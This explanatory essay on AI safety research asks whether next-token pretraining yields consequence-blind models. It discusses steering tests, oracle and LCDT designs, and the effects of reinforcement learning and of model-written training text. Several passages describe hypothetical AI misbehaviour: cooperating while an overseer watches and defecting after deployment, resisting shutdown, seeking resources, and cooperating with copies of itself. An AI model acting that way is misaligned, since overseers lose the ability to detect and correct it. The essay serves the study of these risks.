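Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same problem may help explain why planning appears so late in Qwen-3. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it is penalized once, but teacher forcing still supplies the "an", so the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. They add that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their own mistakes.

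## Whether models are trained to steer the text, and what that means for safety

Pre-caching and look-ahead are part of a model's internal computation. Safety researchers worry more about its output, especially whether training teaches it to choose words for their effect on later text. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, but according to the post from janus's account, people often confuse predicting a whole text accurately with steering it towards something easy to predict.

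### An easy continuation and a hard one

Suppose every training text has two tokens, each 0 or 1. In 30% of the texts, the first token is 0 and the second is always 0. In the other 70%, the first token is 1 and the second is a fair coin flip. A model that steered towards text that is easy to predict would favour 0 as the first token.

Let q be the probability that the model gives to 0 at the start. Its average loss on the first token is

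−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.3. On the second token, the best possible loss is zero after a 0 and log 2, or about 0.69, after a 1. Under teacher forcing, 70% of the texts start with 1 whatever the model predicted, so the second loss averages 0.49 for every value of q. The best q therefore stays at 0.3.

Now suppose the model writes the first token itself, and the second loss is the uncertainty about what follows that token. The model writes a 1 with probability 1 − q, so the second loss is (1 − q) log 2, and the total loss is lowest at q ≈ 0.47. Compared with q = 0.3, the first loss is 0.06 higher and the second is 0.12 lower. The model now overstates the probability of 0 by more than half because a 0 makes its next prediction easier.

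Pretraining uses the first kind of loss. The loss on the second token sends a gradient back to the first position, but only through the hidden states and not through q, as in Oesterheld's model with two output heads. Even if the whole text were scored at once, q = 0.3 would still be best, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which makes the loss on the text the sum of the two token losses.

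A commenter under janus's post took steering to be the usual meaning of non-myopia, and in that sense these models are myopic. The commenter and the post agree on the facts and differ only over the term. The commenter's objection is still fair, because a reader who learns that pretraining "is not value-myopic" could easily conclude that it rewards q = 0.47.

### Tests for steering

Murphy and a co-author looked for steering in fine-tuned models. They prompted a model to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. One answer was abusive and full of conspiracy theories, and the other was a friendly offer of help. They compared only the probabilities of the two letters. Since the letters are harmless, they reasoned that a model avoiding the abusive answer's letter must be anticipating the text it stands for.

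Across 1,088 such prompts, the original GPT-3 models had almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly preferred the letter of the friendly answer. On 1,122 control prompts, where both answers were friendly or both abusive, the same models had only a slight preference for one letter.

Murphy and the co-author later realised that a myopic model could do the same. The letter already appears next to abusive text in the prompt, and a model could learn to avoid it for that reason alone. They designed a follow-up that compares prompts where the letter is a complete answer with prompts that call for the whole answer to be written out. If a model avoids the letter more strongly when it has to write out the answer, it is probably avoiding what it would have to write next. The post describes this experiment as under way and gives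 no results.

A commenter doubted that such tests could identify non-myopia. Developers can make a model inoffensive by stating in the prompt that the AI is never offensive, by fine-tuning the model to imitate one with that prompt, or by penalising offensive conversations with reinforcement learning. A competent model should avoid the letter in all three cases, so the commenter thought it should count as myopic in all or none. Murphy replied that the behaviour has different explanations in these cases. With the prompt, the model is only predicting what such an AI would say, whereas training on whole answers rewards it for anticipating later tokens.

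Murphy is right that the incentives differ, but that means we can't tell from the choice of letter which one produced it. The InstructGPT models are even harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained most of them on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that raters had given top marks. If this was ordinary next-token training, a model could learn to avoid the bad letter because bad answers had become rare in its data.

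Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a cleaner test, though of learning algorithms rather than finished models. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a recommender system causes such a shift if it drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

In the test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so with a squared-error loss the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. A false prediction just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step, but makes the other number fully predictable at the next.

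Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent ignored this opportunity and so passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With the same loss function, the learners now often failed. Selecting learners by their results rewards them for how their predictions affect the next step, which gradient descent alone does not do.

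The result matters for language models because developers also select among versions of a model. If they choose the version that keeps users talking longest, they add an incentive to steer the text, even if every version learned only from next-token prediction. Selecting for the lowest loss on a fixed set of texts adds no such incentive.

In a second test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowers its present reward and raises its next one. Some programs trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, learned to cooperate even though their settings gave future rewards no weight.

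*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, posted on 24 November 2023 by one of the paper's authors, proposes giving this game to language models but reports no results. The author expects pretraining to produce a consequence-blind model, for the reasons given in the post from janus's account, but wants to check. One option is to explain the game in a prompt, though a failure would be hard to interpret. The other is to fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding only the present move. If the model still cooperated with its future self, the author would take this as fairly strong evidence that the model is malign.

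A commenter replied that the model might cooperate because it is imitating a person who would, and that nobody has a good way to tell whether this is the reason. The author suggested testing the model on material so unlike its training data that it can't rely on imitation, such as an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

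### Safety designs that rely on myopia

A system that ignores the effects of its actions has no instrumental reason to gather resources, resist being shut down or pretend to be well behaved. Researchers tried to design such systems before anyone asked whether language models already worked this way.

One design is the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, but its answers can still change the world. For example, a forecast of high profits may attract investors. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward. The reward is

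R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a score whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in this way. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For that company, a system rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would have to forecast 10.5, the only forecast that would match the resulting profit.

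*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the design in terms of incentives. The state of the actual world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that world. Pretraining on human text is similar, as the post from janus's account points out, because the model's prediction had no influence on the text it is scored against. In both cases, predictions can be wrong once people act on them, a drawback the post accepts as worthwhile for easier alignment.

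*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* builds myopia into how an agent makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Under Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT), it does the same, but first removes from its model of the world any influence its action would have on anyone's decisions, including its own later ones.

The post tests this on a simple model of deception. An agent can't tell whether it is still in training, where an overseer is watching, or already deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting after deployment earns 4. An ordinary agent has a reason to cooperate until nobody is watching. An LCDT agent believes its actions can't affect the overseer, so it sees no point in waiting. It defects immediately, and its developers find out during training.

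Ignoring its influence on other agents makes an LCDT agent much less useful. It can't even ask a human to open a door, because it assumes that asking would make no difference. One commenter noted that if a human provides its reward, the agent is indifferent between all its actions. LCDT also works only if the agent's model labels people as agents. If the model represents a person as a mechanism without that label, LCDT doesn't stop the agent from deceiving them. An LCDT agent can also still carry out long plans that don't involve anyone else's decisions.

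Because of these limits, the LCDT post recommends such agents mainly for simulating other systems, which is close to what a pretrained language model does. But a language model has no explicit diagram in which engineers could cut the links, so LCDT is more a way to think about consequence-blindness than a method for training it.

A third proposal is myopic training, which blocks the gradient between positions. A commenter under the 2023 post suggested that this might make models easier to interpret, because the way transformers prepare for later tokens is indirect and strange. Myopic training makes prediction worse, by 0.12 in the GPT-2 experiment and probably by more in larger models. It would not remove look-ahead that helps with the present token. Pretraining on human text doesn't create an incentive to steer, so myopic training would not remove one.

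None of these designs guarantees good behaviour. A consequence-blind model can still imitate people who seek power. If a story's villain is planning a coup, a good prediction continues the plan. The post from janus's account points out that the power would go to the character rather than the model predicting it, but the character could still do harm if someone has connected the model to real tools. Developers would still have to find a character that reliably behaves well.

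The post from janus's account warns that a system with prediction myopia may still act for the sake of the future, citing *Open Problems in Myopia* by Mark Xu and Hubinger. Xu and Hubinger describe an imitator that gives the future no weight, and so never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier. But if it suspects that it is in a simulation, it might give whatever answer it expects the people running the simulation to reward immediately. It might also cooperate with systems it cannot affect, expecting them to reason in the same way.

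The most general limit is that a myopic training goal need not produce a myopic model. According to the post, the two are more likely to match with next-token prediction than with other kinds of training. But it also reports that many researchers expect any system that can solve hard planning problems to be non-myopic inside, and it offers no way to check.

### When models wrote the training text

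The argument against steering assumes that the model's behaviour did not influence the text it learns from. If a model were trained on coin flips it generated itself, accuracy would no longer determine what it should predict. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.3 would produce 30% heads, so its prediction would be accurate, as would a prediction of 0.9. A model that always produces heads would have the lowest possible loss. The post raises concerns about such cases because it isn't clear what a model predicting itself should output, and because a growing share of training text comes from language models.

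A commenter replied that no recursion occurs, because the model that wrote the text is distinct from the model learning from it. This is correct within a single training run, since the text already exists, and in the two-token example q = 0.3 remains the best answer no matter who wrote it. But a different system can still bring back the dependence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first could then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Another commenter compared the situation to predicting a clone, where it may be easiest to ask what you would do yourself. A model that predicts its near-copies this way uses its own behaviour as evidence about the text.

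Training text about AI influences how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the training text was documents written by other language models, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which an AI assistant has to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

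| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios. The effect of the bad ones was small and did not carry over. Part of the difference remained after later fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. These are multiple-choice answers, so they measure a model's predictions about what an AI assistant would do more directly than they measure what the model would do on a real task.

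None of this requires the models to steer the text, since they learned from their data how AI assistants behave and predicted accordingly. The 2023 post had suggested using model-written text in this way to shape what a model predicts about itself, and Tice and colleagues show that it can work. A feedback loop could still form over several generations, as people write about what models do and later models learn from those accounts. No single training run would reward a model for exploiting that loop, but developers might reinforce that behavior when they choose which models to keep.

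The post also says that larger models often notice they are generating the text themselves, because their own writing drifts away from anything in the training data. Matt Goldenberg commented that it would be very surprising to see models write that they are language models unless a prompt had told them so. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali reported the same experience as the post, with a larger model whose outputs Ali was not allowed to share, and expected the finding to hold up if a program chose the samples at random. Goldenberg agreed that such an experiment would be convincing. janus replied that many users of base models (models that have had only pretraining) had noticed the phenomenon, and that researchers janus was mentoring were trying to measure it.

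Another commenter later asked for an update, arguing that training would penalise any claim to be a language model unless the training text contained such claims. No one in the thread answered. Later evidence supports parts of the idea without settling it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model can detect a concept injected into its earlier hidden states, but they asked it directly and didn't test whether it recognises its own writing. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI and menacing machines flagged 9.3% of their web data. A base model trained on such data could call itself a language model because that is a likely continuation, so such a claim would be weaker evidence of self-awareness today than in 2023.

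### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning removes the main assumption behind consequence-blindness, because the model writes the text itself and training makes the tokens that led to a high reward more likely. In the two-token example, suppose the model writes 0 as the first token with probability q, then earns a reward of 1 if it guesses the second token correctly. Its expected reward is q + (1 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 1, so the model maximizes its reward by always writing 0, regardless of how often 0 occurs in human text.

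A commenter made this point after OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which says that o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when one isn't working. Each token o1 writes becomes part of its input and can help or hinder the rest of the reasoning. The commenter concluded that o1 is definitely not consequence-blind and that training on outcomes makes a model more consequentialist.

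Developers train today's deployed models this way, with reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs after pretraining. The 2023 post already called imitation followed by reinforcement learning the dominant approach. Its argument for consequence-blindness therefore covers only the pretraining of deployed models.

Reinforcement learning probably also encourages models to plan. Murphy and the co-author expected this because a model that anticipates the rest of its answer can earn a higher score for the whole. A commenter on Murphy's post thought the change might be smaller than it sounds. A pretrained model already predicts where a sentence is heading, and reinforcement learning may mostly train it to act on those predictions.

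Text generated by models trained with reinforcement learning can also be used to pretrain later models. Willison (2025) quoted gwern's view that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next one. Developers can take a session that eventually reached the right answer, cut the dead ends and train the successor on the clean version. Even if the successor learns only by next-token prediction, it learns to imitate text that was selected for leading to the right answer.
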